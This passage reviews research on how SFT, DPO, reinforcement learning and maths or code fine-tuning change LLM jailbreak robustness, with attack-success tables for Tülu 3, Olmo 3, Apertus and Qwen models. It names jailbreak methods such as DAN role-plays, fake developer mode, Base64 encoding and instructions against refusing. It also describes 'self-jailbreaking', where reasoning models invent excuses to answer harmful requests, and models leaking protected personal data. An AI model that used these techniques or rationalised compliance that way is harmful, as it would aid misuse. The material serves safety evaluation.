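Chang and colleagues tested only finished models, so their study can't show what each stage of post-training contributed. Some open projects release a checkpoint after every stage, which lets outsiders test the model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

SFT made models much harder to jailbreak than their base models in both pipelines that allow the comparison, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. In later stages, Tülu 3 and the direct-answer version of Olmo 3 became easier to jailbreak as their maths scores rose, while the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length became harder to jailbreak.

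### Tülu 3 gains, then loses

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the four released checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. They took 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and gave each attack up to ten tries per request, counting it as a success if any try worked. They repeated the whole test with ten seeds. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) beside the GSM8K maths scores that Lambert and colleagues reported for the same stages, all as percentages.

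| Checkpoint | GSM8K | ASR, gradient search | ASR, rewriting | ASR, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SFT | 76.2 | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| DPO | 84.3 | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| RLVR | 87.6 | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The move from base to SFT is the largest, though it starts from a model that barely refuses anything.

DPO then undid much of the gain, raising ASR by 21 points for gradient search, 33 for rewriting and 17 for templates. RLVR added another 23 points for templates but only 2 for gradient search and 4 for rewriting. The 2-point change is negligible, and the 4-point change is too small to support a conclusion.

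Results were much the same on JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests. All three ASRs rose by 22 to 34 points at DPO, and RLVR then added 15 points for templates, 4 for rewriting and none for gradient search. The two benchmarks share some requests, so the second is only partly an independent check.

The final model kept about two-thirds of the SFT gain against gradient search, a third against rewriting and only a fifth against templates. The template result looks starker with ten tries than it would with one. If every try had the same independent chance of success, ASRs of 50%, 67% and 90% would correspond to roughly 7%, 10% and 21% per try, which is still a threefold increase.

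The 95% intervals are 3 points or less either way, but they don't account for how much results would vary if someone trained Tülu 3 again. Chang and colleagues' smaller models were typically about 3.4 points from their recipe's average. By that rough guide, luck in training could explain changes of 2 to 4 points, but probably not changes of 17 to 33 points.

A more specific problem with the rewriting results is that the judge received the rewritten prompt rather than the original request, and the two can be very different. In one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' examples, the original request was for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the prompt had become a question about how to set up a file-sharing program for open-source software. The SFT model answered helpfully, as it should, and the judge counted a successful jailbreak. Some of the 33-point rise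 at DPO could therefore come from a more helpful model answering more of these harmless rewrites. The template and gradient attacks keep the original request in the prompt, so this problem affects their results much less.

From SFT onward, the model became easier to jailbreak as its maths improved, but the sizes of the changes don't match well. GSM8K rose by 3.3 points at RLVR, and of the three attacks, only the templates became much more effective. If better reasoning made the model easier to attack, rewriting and gradient search should probably have gained more too. RLVR also rewarded the model for obeying precise instructions, and several of the templates contain such instructions, such as to answer in bullet points with no disclaimers.

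### Olmo 3 under plain requests

Olmo 3 has two main branches after the base model. Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of both branches on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The researchers sent each request once, without a jailbreak, and a language model judged whether the final answer gave real help. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests and 35.4% of the AILuminate requests.

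The next table shows the later checkpoints' unsafe rates beside four results from Ettinger and colleagues. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and AIME 2025 consists of competition maths problems. DoAnythingNow and WildJailbreak are jailbreak tests, and their ASRs in the table are 100 minus the refusal rates the developers published. All figures are percentages.

| 7B checkpoint | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | SORRY-Bench unsafe rate | AILuminate unsafe rate | DoAnythingNow ASR | WildJailbreak ASR |
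|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct SFT | 20.0 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 19.1 |
| Instruct DPO | 18.8 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 17.1 | 27.5 |
| Instruct final | 29.5 | 32.5 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.8 | 30.9 |
| Think SFT | 67.8 | 57.6 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 80.7 | 76.6 |
| Think DPO | 75.1 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 80.4 | 72.5 |
| Think final | 75.2 | 64.6 | 7.6 | 15.3 | 76.6 | 61.0 |

SFT again accounts for most of the improvement over the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct branch scored slightly worse at the end (3.9%) than after SFT (3.0%), a difference of four answers out of 436. Latif and colleagues also got 3.9% when they reran the SFT checkpoint with the same settings, so the difference is no larger than the variation between two runs of the same model.

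The rise on AILuminate is harder to dismiss as noise. The unsafe rate roughly doubled, from 4.8% at SFT to 9.8% at the final stage, or about 60 more unsafe answers. A second run of the SFT checkpoint gave 5.4%, a difference of only 0.6 points. Most of the increase came at DPO, and the 0.9 points added at the final stage could easily be noise.

Even the flat result on SORRY-Bench depends on the judge. The benchmark's own judge decides whether an answer fulfils the request, and it generally counts far more answers as failures. By that measure, the Instruct branch's failure rate rose from 14.2% after SFT to 24.9% after DPO, and was 24.1% at the end. The second run of the SFT checkpoint gave 14.7%, so the rise is well outside the variation between runs. The two results may differ because the later checkpoints give more partial help, which the stricter definition of "unsafe" leaves out.

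The Think branch got worse during DPO and recovered during reinforcement learning. It ended slightly below its SFT level on SORRY-Bench and slightly above it on AILuminate. Its rates were higher than Instruct's at every stage, but the two branches differ in much more than whether they reason.

### Olmo 3 under jailbreaks

The developers' own safety tables include jailbreak tests, but their version of HarmBench uses 320 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Its results therefore aren't comparable with the HarmBench figures for Tülu 3. DoAnythingNow puts harmful requests inside well-known role-play templates. WildJailbreak has 2,000 adversarial prompts that are more varied, and JailbreakTrigger, part of the TrustLLM benchmark, has 400 prompts that use 13 attack methods. StrongReject covers 37 jailbreak techniques. All of these tests use fixed prompts rather than attacks that adapt to each checkpoint.

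The 7B Instruct model became easier to jailbreak on all four tests between SFT and the final checkpoint. ASR rose from 10.0% to 24.8% on DoAnythingNow and from 19.1% to 30.9% on WildJailbreak, where sampling error with 2,000 prompts is only about 2 points either way. ASR on JailbreakTrigger stayed level at DPO and then rose from 14.8% to 20.8%. On StrongReject, where a higher score is safer, the model fell from 93.5 to 88.1. Ettinger and colleagues didn't use StrongReject during development, so they couldn't have picked checkpoints based on their scores on it.

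Over the same stages, the model's unsafe rate on plain HarmBench requests fell from 12.3% to 5.1%. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that each stage improved safety. But on AILuminate, which also uses plain requests, the model became less safe. The two benchmarks use different judges and cover different harms, and AILuminate includes topics such as specialised advice that may be closer to ordinary questions.

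An overall safety score can hide the loss as well. The developers average six tests, and the 7B Instruct model's score rose slightly, from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO. One of the tests, WildJailbreak, averages results on harmful prompts with results on harmless prompts written to look like attacks. ASR on the harmful prompts rose 8.4 points after DPO, but refusals of the harmless ones fell from 11.9% to 3.6%, and this 8.3-point improvement almost cancelled the rise in ASR.

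That tradeoff may have been worthwhile, because an assistant that refuses one in eight harmless prompts of this kind will annoy people, and some of the SFT model's robustness came from refusing too readily. But "safety stayed the same" describes the change poorly.

The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model shows larger changes. DPO raised its WildJailbreak ASR from 16.5% to 48.5% and cut its refusals of the harmless prompts from 13.1% to 0.4%. Reinforcement learning then lowered ASR to 39.5% and raised the AIME 2025 score from 23.3% to 57.9%. Robustness on this test therefore partly recovered during the stage with the largest gain in maths. Scores on DoAnythingNow and JailbreakTrigger hardly changed during that stage.

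Think is a counterexample to any general rule that later stages weaken a model. At 7B, DPO left ASR almost unchanged on DoAnythingNow and JailbreakTrigger and lowered it on WildJailbreak. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on all three, by 4 to 12 points, and raised the StrongReject score from 75.5 to 79.0. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 0.9% and 1.5% throughout, so the model wasn't just refusing more of everything. But it started out very weak, and the final 7B Think model still complied with about three-quarters of the DoAnythingNow prompts, compared with a quarter for Instruct.

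### Apertus runs the stages in another order

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use DPO before reinforcement learning, so comparing them doesn't show whether the order matters. Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, uses SFT, then RLVR, then DPO. The smaller version has one more stage, which trains it to follow a charter its developers wrote.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) compared the checkpoints and found that post-training did not consistently improve safety. But the main tests measured confidentiality failures and used no jailbreak prompts. In these tests, a system prompt contained invented personal records for three people, including the user, and forbade the model to reveal the other two people's data to the user. The user then asked, in a sentence or two, for another person's details.

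When the user asked outright for someone's social security number and diagnosis, the finished 8B model leaked protected information in 26% of cases and the finished 70B model in 4%. When the user supplied a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, the rates rose to 96% and 95%, respectively.

A model needs different skills to pass this test than to resist a jailbreak. A social security number isn't dangerous in itself, so the model has to follow a rule and notice that correcting a mistake would break it. To resist a jailbreak, it has to recognise a disguised harmful request. Apertus therefore adds to the evidence that more post-training doesn't guarantee safer behaviour, but it can't show whether Tülu 3 would have stayed more robust with DPO at the end.

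### What a stage label leaves out

The Tülu 3 results aren't enough to conclude that SFT protects a model and DPO weakens it, because checkpoints with the same stage label can differ widely in robustness. Olmo 3's developers trained Instruct SFT starting from the Think SFT checkpoint because this improved its benchmark scores. Although both checkpoints are labeled "SFT", the DoAnythingNow ASR fell from 80.7% at Think SFT to 10.0% at Instruct SFT, the largest change in either table.

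The number of safety examples doesn't explain the difference. Think SFT used about 90,000 safety prompts (4% of its data) and Instruct SFT used about 110,000 (5%), from the same three collections. But for Think, Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, write the reasoning and answers to the safety prompts. For Instruct, they used answers without reasoning and replaced those from older GPT models with ones from GPT-4.1. The starting checkpoint and the rest of the training data also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change.

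DPO raises a similar problem. Safety prompts made up about 10% of the Instruct preference data, twice their share in SFT, but ASR went up. One possible explanation is that the preferred answers were not always refusals. In many of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen 3 model, on the principle that the larger model's answers are usually better. With reasoning switched off, as it was for these pairs, the larger model complied with 74% of WildJailbreak's harmful test prompts.

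"Reinforcement learning" also refers to different kinds of training. The Olmo 3 developers added code and general chat to the kinds of task used for Tülu 3, and had a language model score the chat answers. Even within Olmo 3 at 7B, this stage lowered the WildJailbreak ASR by 11.5 points in the Think branch but raised it by 3.4 points in the Instruct branch. The Instruct stage used easier maths and code problems and much shorter answers, and started from a model with a far lower ASR.

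The effect of each stage may also depend on the order, since each starts from the model the previous one produced. DPO might damage refusals only when SFT has just taught them, or reinforcement learning might do less harm if DPO didn't come first. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a 7B Think SFT checkpoint without DPO, and compared the results on chat and maths benchmarks. Running the jailbreak tests on the same pair of models would be an easy way to find out what DPO contributes.

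They also tried adding safety data on its own to small SFT mixes, but again compared capability scores. The average score rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in the Think trial and fell from 29.0 to 27.0 in the Instruct trial, where one coding score dropped from 23.2 to 14.0. So the same kind of data may reduce capability in one recipe but not in another.

The agreement between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the Allen Institute for AI and Olmo 3 reuses safety prompts from Tülu 3. Their large gain at SFT followed by a partial loss may be common in post-training, or it may partly reflect one group's data and habits. The Nova 2 and Claude checkpoints don't help much in deciding between these explanations, because their developers didn't publish results by stage.

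### The same stage, run for longer

One comparison in the Olmo 3 report avoids most of these problems because it keeps the method, the training prompts and the earlier stages the same. Ettinger and colleagues released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| 32B Think checkpoint | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
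|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| HarmBench unsafe rate, plain requests | 26.5% | 10.3% |
| DoAnythingNow ASR | 79.8% | 45.3% |
| WildJailbreak ASR | 74.4% | 28.3% |
| JailbreakTrigger ASR | 26.7% | 13.6% |

Coding stayed level, maths improved, and ASR fell by about half or more on two of the three jailbreak tests and by more than 40% on the third. ASR fell even though the data had no separate safety category, whereas RLVR made Tülu 3 less resistant to templates. The model became much better at both following instructions and refusing jailbreaks, which complicates Amazon's suggestion that the two compete. The judge that scored the chat answers may have rewarded refusals of harmful chat prompts, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

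The longer training also raised the model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 0.3% to 7.7%, so some of the improvement probably came from refusing more in general. That increase of about 7 points is small compared with the 46-point fall in ASR on the benchmark's harmful prompts. This is a single run with two published endpoints, and ASR may not have fallen steadily between them.

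## What happens to robustness as a model is fine-tuned on maths or code?

Even the longer Olmo 3.1 run mixed maths, code, instruction following and chat, so it can't show how training on maths alone affects a model's refusals. In narrower experiments, researchers train a finished assistant further on one harmless skill, then test both that skill and the model's safety. In the main comparison of this kind, training models to imitate worked solutions weakened refusals a lot, while rewarding correct answers weakened them only slightly. But the models trained by imitation also learned far more maths. Most of these experiments also used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

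### Six ways to learn the same maths

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, using six training objectives and budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. All the runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They then measured each model's GSM8K accuracy and tried five fixed jailbreaks on it. Two were role-plays, a "do anything now" (DAN) prompt and a shorter one. The others asked for a Wikipedia article, for a translation into Zulu followed by a response, or for an answer that began by happily agreeing.

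SFT minimises this loss:

*L*(SFT) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the example solution, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the problem and the earlier tokens of the solution. The sum (Σ) runs over every token in the solution. The loss has no safety term, so any change in refusals is a side effect.

For DPO, with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is:

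*L*(DPO) = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap Δ counts. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The formula is shown as it appears in the paper, whereas standard DPO measures both probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages large changes.

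Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a comparison of this kind to SFT:

*L*(ORPO) = *L*(SFT) − λ log σ(Δ)

The SFT term applies to the preferred answer, which stops the model from lowering its loss much by making both answers unlikely. λ, set to 0.05 here, is the weight of the comparison. Standard ORPO compares odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of probabilities, hence the name.

The other three objectives are variations on SFT. Conditional fine-tuning puts a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to half of the prompts that asks for some bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy, in the hope that the model will tie the behaviour to the instruction and not show it otherwise. KL-regularized tuning adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the model being tuned and those of the model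 it started from.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found similar ASRs for all six objectives at 25,000 and 50,000 tokens. The ASRs diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, rising most steeply under SFT and DPO as maths accuracy improved. At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with an ASR of 9.3%, and ORPO reached 60.0% with an ASR of 8.7%. On these figures, ORPO gave up 13.5 points of accuracy for an ASR only 0.6 points lower, which is a poor trade. The text doesn't give the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much either version improved at maths.

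The researchers repeated the experiment on four other models from the Gemma and Qwen families. At 25,000 tokens, the results depended mostly on the starting model. By 400,000 tokens, the objective had begun to matter more.

### The averages disagree with the headline

The paper also reports each objective's mean ASR over all budgets and all five attacks, in percent:

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering questions | Legal reasoning | Cybersecurity |
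|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| KL-regularized | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

On GSM8K, SFT has the second-lowest average and KL-regularized tuning the highest, and their 95% intervals don't overlap (7.3–9.7% and 9.9–13.1%). This is hard to reconcile with the headline result, because if all six objectives started level and SFT then rose fastest, SFT should have one of the highest averages. Perhaps SFT rose steeply from a lower start, or only under certain attacks. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because the paper's main curve showing the divergence covers only the DAN role-play.

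The ORPO figures are also odd, because the paper describes ORPO as halting the rise in attack success rate (ASR) and sometimes reversing it, yet ASR was 8.7% at the largest budget and 6.8% on average. If both figures cover the same attacks, ORPO models were easier to jailbreak at the largest budget than on average.

The objectives barely differ outside GSM8K. On the other three datasets, the largest spread is 1.6 points, and every interval extends 1.7 to 1.9 points either way. So the claim that the choice of objective drives robustness depends on one dataset, the largest budgets and particular attacks.

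The training data also differed between objectives. For DPO and ORPO, Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected answers, so these models were trained against unsafe responses while the SFT models were not. Comparing DPO with ORPO avoids this problem, and ORPO's average on GSM8K was 2.3 points lower than DPO's. But ORPO also learned less maths at small and medium budgets, so the gap may simply reflect a smaller change to the model. Comparing the two at equal accuracy would be a fairer test.

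Jailbreak tests also missed some changes in the models. On questions that probe for narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic answers, models trained with inoculation prompting drifted about as much as those trained with SFT at large budgets, while models trained with KL regularization hardly drifted. KL-regularized tuning had one of the best results on these personality questions despite having the worst average ASR on GSM8K.

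### Rewarding answers instead of imitating them

RLVR gives a model no solutions to imitate, so it might disturb refusals less than SFT does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models built from Qwen 2.5, six trained with RLVR on maths or code and two with SFT on worked reasoning. It compared each model with the one it started from, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. The prompts are plain requests, although the paper calls the benchmarks adversarial, so the results are unsafe rates, not jailbreak ASRs.

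The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by 24.8 points after SFT (22.7 to 26.7). On a second classifier's harmfulness scale of 0 to 4, scores barely changed after RLVR and rose by 0.83 after SFT.

The RLVR average combines two opposite results, so this table lists the models by starting point. The harmful rates come from BeaverTails, the largest of the five datasets, with 1,000 prompts. MATH500 and AIME 2024 are maths benchmarks, and all figures are percentages before and after training.

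| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | RLVR | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 | 26.1 → 28.2 |
| 7B maths | RLVR | 63.6 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 | 62.6 → 52.6 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | RLVR | 77.2 → 76.2 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 14.3 → 17.1 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | RLVR | 81.6 → 82.2 | 13.3 → 16.7 | 9.9 → 15.7 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | SFT (OpenThinker) | 81.6 → 93.2 | 13.3 → 60.0 | 9.9 → 27.5 |
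| 32B instruction-tuned | SFT (s1.1) | 81.6 → 91.6 | 13.3 → 53.3 | 9.9 → 50.3 |

The improvement comes entirely from two models that started from the 7B maths model, which already gave harmful answers to most of the BeaverTails prompts and so had little safety to lose. Their harmful rates fell by about 9 and 20 points across all five datasets. The three RLVR models that started from instruction-tuned versions became slightly less safe, by about 2.3 points on average. For the 32B model, the rise on BeaverTails from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be sampling error. "RLVR maintains safety" therefore somewhat overstates the result for the models that most resemble a real assistant, though SFT made the same 32B model much less safe than RLVR did.

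But SFT also improved that model's maths far more, raising its AIME score by 40 to 47 points, compared with 3.4 for RLVR. The RLVR model may have kept most of its refusals because training barely changed it. A fair comparison would train the model with each method to the same maths score. The 7B base model is better evidence for RLVR, since it gained nearly 14 points on MATH500 while its harmful rate on BeaverTails rose only 2.1 points. But it too had fewer refusals to lose than an instruction-tuned model.

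The narrow intervals are also misleading because they reflect thousands of prompts but only six RLVR models and two SFT models. The two SFT models started at the same point and ended at 27.5% and 50.3%, so a third could easily have produced a different result.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why RLVR should preserve safety. They treat an answer as following one of several paths. RLVR raises the probability of paths that tend to end in a correct answer, while a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. The best possible compromise between the two is:

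*q*(*r*) = *p*(*r*) × exp(*g*(*r*)/β) / *Z*

Here *p*(*r*) is the probability that the starting model takes path *r*, *q*(*r*) is the probability after training, and *g*(*r*) is the chance that the path leads to a correct answer. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the strength of the KL penalty, and a smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point.

If *s*(*r*) is the chance that path *r* is safe, the change in average safety is:

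Cov(*s*, *w*) / E[*w*], where *w* = exp(*g*/β)

E is the average over the starting model's paths. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if more successful paths tend to be safer and negative if they tend to be less safe. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

A small link between the two can still matter a lot. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a careful path, which is correct 80% of the time and always safe, and an eager path, which is correct 90% of the time and safe half the time. Its answers are safe 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, training raises the share of eager answers to 73%, and safety falls to 63%. With β = 0.001, the value used for the 32B model, the optimal policy takes the eager path practically every time, and safety falls to 50%.

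For cases like this, the paper's worst-case limit on the change in safety is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the path probabilities have moved. This guarantee is weak when β is very small. If each path is either right or wrong and the starting model gets a problem right half the time, the limit is then 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Even for a problem it gets right 90% of the time, the limit is 33 points.

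The more serious problem is that the proof treats every prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for each one. For a harmful request that never earns a reward, the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. But a real model uses the same weights for maths problems and harmful requests, so training on one can change its behaviour on the other. The theorem excludes this effect, which is the reason to worry about fine-tuning on maths.

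The KL penalty may not be essential. Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and the Think models still became harder to jailbreak during that stage.

### Why Tülu 3 came out differently

The ASR of template attacks on Tülu 3 rose from 67% to 90% during RLVR. This seems to flatly contradict Cho and colleagues, though the difference in tests could explain much of the disagreement. For each of the attacker's ten tries, Ehghaghi and colleagues picked one of eight templates at random, including role-plays, a fake developer mode, orders not to refuse and Base64 encoding. A model can become weaker against such tricks while still refusing plain requests, as Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model did with those in HarmBench.

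The starting points also matter. Tülu 3 had already been through SFT and DPO when RLVR began, so its refusal rate had room to fall. The most comparable Qwen models are the instruction-tuned ones, which also became less safe, though only slightly. For models that already refuse, the two studies' results therefore differ more in the size of the change than in its direction.

The two studies also used different rewards. Tülu 3 was rewarded for following precise instructions, which may have made it more vulnerable to jailbreak templates that contain such instructions, but neither study varied the reward alone. Running the templates on the Qwen models and plain requests on the Tülu 3 checkpoints would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

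### One reward at a time

A set of Olmo 3 models called RL-Zero shows the effects of different rewards more clearly. Ettinger and colleagues trained these five models by reinforcement learning directly from the 7B base model, skipping SFT and DPO. They trained four of them on one kind of task each and the fifth on a mix. Latif and colleagues then sent them the same plain harmful requests they had sent to the other Olmo 3 checkpoints. The last column gives the results from SORRY-Bench's own judge, and all figures are percentages.

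| Model | SORRY-Bench unsafe rate | AILuminate unsafe rate | SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Maths | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| General chat | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| Mix | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

Fine-tuning on maths had no clear effect. The maths model's unsafe rate was about 4 points below the base model's on one benchmark and about 4 points above it on the other, and sampling error could account for either difference. Fine-tuning on code lowered the rate by 13.3 points on SORRY-Bench but only 2.6 on AILuminate. Comparisons with the base model are not very reliable, because Latif and colleagues gave it raw text to continue and used a chat format for the other models.

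The differences among the RL-Zero models are large and more trustworthy. The model trained on general chat had more than five times the SORRY-Bench unsafe rate of the one trained on instruction following. The rewards may explain why. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a language model scores chat, while programs score the other three tasks. A base model rewarded for answering whatever people ask, without having first learned to refuse, may well learn to answer harmful requests too.

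The low unsafe rate for instruction following is harder to interpret, because the model might be refusing more often or just writing useless answers, and either would lower the rate. The result counts against the simple idea that rewarding obedience makes a model comply with any harmful request. It doesn't rule out the narrower explanation for Tülu 3, because plain requests lack the formatting orders and other instructions found in the templates.

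The mixed model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 20.2%, compared with an average of 31.7% for the four specialists, so including general chat in a mixture doesn't necessarily do as much harm as training on it alone. But none of the five models had the refusal training that a normal assistant gets, so the results show how a reward affects a model that starts with few refusals, not how quickly it would reduce refusals in a model already trained to refuse.

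### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Plaut (2026) studied that erosion directly in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using agents, which are models that take actions using tools. The agents were first trained to behave safely and then trained on something else. The test was ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of its requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's diabetes medication but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose and changed the record. Afterwards, it asked for the dose.

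Plaut trained four open models with DPO, in some cases on safety alone or helpfulness alone and in others on one after the other. The measure of how much safety survived was:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A persistence of 0 means helpfulness training removed all the earlier safety gains, and 1 means it left them intact. Suppose a model scores 1.5 out of 3 for safety after helpfulness training alone and 2.5 after safety training alone. If it scores 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence is 0.84, or 84%.

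The actual average was also 84% at both DPO settings tested, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. When the order was reversed, safety training erased nearly all the helpfulness gains, with an average persistence of 11% at one setting and 4% at the other.

This is more encouraging than the Tülu 3 result, where DPO undid much of the robustness gained in SFT. But the agents that stayed safe also stayed less helpful than those trained only on helpfulness. Across all the training combinations, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated (*R*² = 0.77, so a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation). Training on both goals at once led to a compromise that fell on the same line, even though some of the example answers were both safe and helpful.

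Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, in which case it had little chance to weaken anything. Tülu 3's DPO stage, by contrast, clearly improved the model's maths. The agent experiment also didn't use jailbreaks, so an agent could keep all its caution about medication doses and still be jailbroken by a role-play prompt.

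## Does step-by-step reasoning help a model resist?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning, often called a trace, before they answer. This could help a model detect when a role-play disguises a harmful request. It's hard to tell whether the trace itself helps, because a reasoning model has usually had extra training as well.

Whether step-by-step reasoning helps depends heavily on the training. Turning reasoning on in Qwen3 models made their answers slightly less safe, and models trained to reason about harmless maths and code lost most of their refusals. But two projects that also trained models to handle harmful requests made them much harder to jailbreak, and the models' maths scores held steady or rose.

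### The same weights with thinking on and off

Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning ("thinking") on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes at four model sizes, using the same plain requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench that they sent to the Olmo 3 checkpoints. The table shows the change from thinking off to thinking on, in percent, according to three judges.

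| Model size | Unsafe answers, main judge | Unsafe AILuminate answers, Llama Guard 2 | SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled, its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 → 52.8 | 20.1 → 33.3 | 68.8 → 82.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 → 40.8 | 9.3 → 21.8 | 50.6 → 72.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 → 18.9 | 4.3 → 10.1 | 31.3 → 53.2 |
| 8B | 18.3 → 20.0 | 3.6 → 9.1 | 37.1 → 58.6 |

Latif and colleagues checked the main judge's results with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the requests where one mode gave a safe answer and the other an unsafe one, and tests whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. The increase was significant at the three smaller sizes but not quite at 8 billion parameters (*p* = 0.0535).

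That near miss isn't very reassuring, because the increases for the same model were much larger under the other two judges. SORRY-Bench's judge is stricter, so thinking may mostly increase partial help. In some of the study's other tests, this judge's input also included the reasoning. If it did here too, that could explain part of the rise.

The main judge also scored the traces separately. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was harmful, the unsafe rate was 5.2 to 13.4 points higher with thinking on, a clearly significant increase at every size. But this measure is biased against thinking, since a model with thinking off has no trace to score. It matters most for open models, whose users can read the reasoning. The traces were unsafe less often than the answers at every size, so some harmful answers must have followed reasoning that the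 judge rated safe.

Latif and colleagues also reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, which is closer to a jailbreak test. Under the most effective style, the models fulfilled 92.6% to 95.3% of requests with thinking off and 97.9% to 99.1% with it on. Thinking didn't protect the models against the most effective rewordings, though the rates were already so high without it that they could not have risen much.

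These models are small, and the two larger ones ran in compressed form. The increase measured by the main judge was smaller for those two, but four model sizes are too few to predict how thinking affects a leading commercial model.

### Models that supply their own excuses

Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models trained on harmless maths or code often invent an excuse for a harmful request as they reason. A model might assume that the user is a security professional or is writing a story, even though the user never said so. These excuses resemble the ones people put in jailbreak prompts, hence the name.

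The researchers sent 313 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT to nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These included three s1.1 models, two models that DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's reasoning, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers 60% to 95% of the time, while the models they were built from did so less than 5% of the time.

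GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as unsafe, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. This low threshold probably inflates the absolute rates, but it can't explain the gap, because the same judge scored the original models. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, so a large share had some other cause.

The nine models were trained in different ways, mostly with SFT. The paper lists two as trained only by reinforcement learning, but one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, was built on a DeepSeek model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning. That leaves only one model as evidence against Cho and colleagues' finding that RLVR barely changed unsafe rates, so the disagreement is weak.

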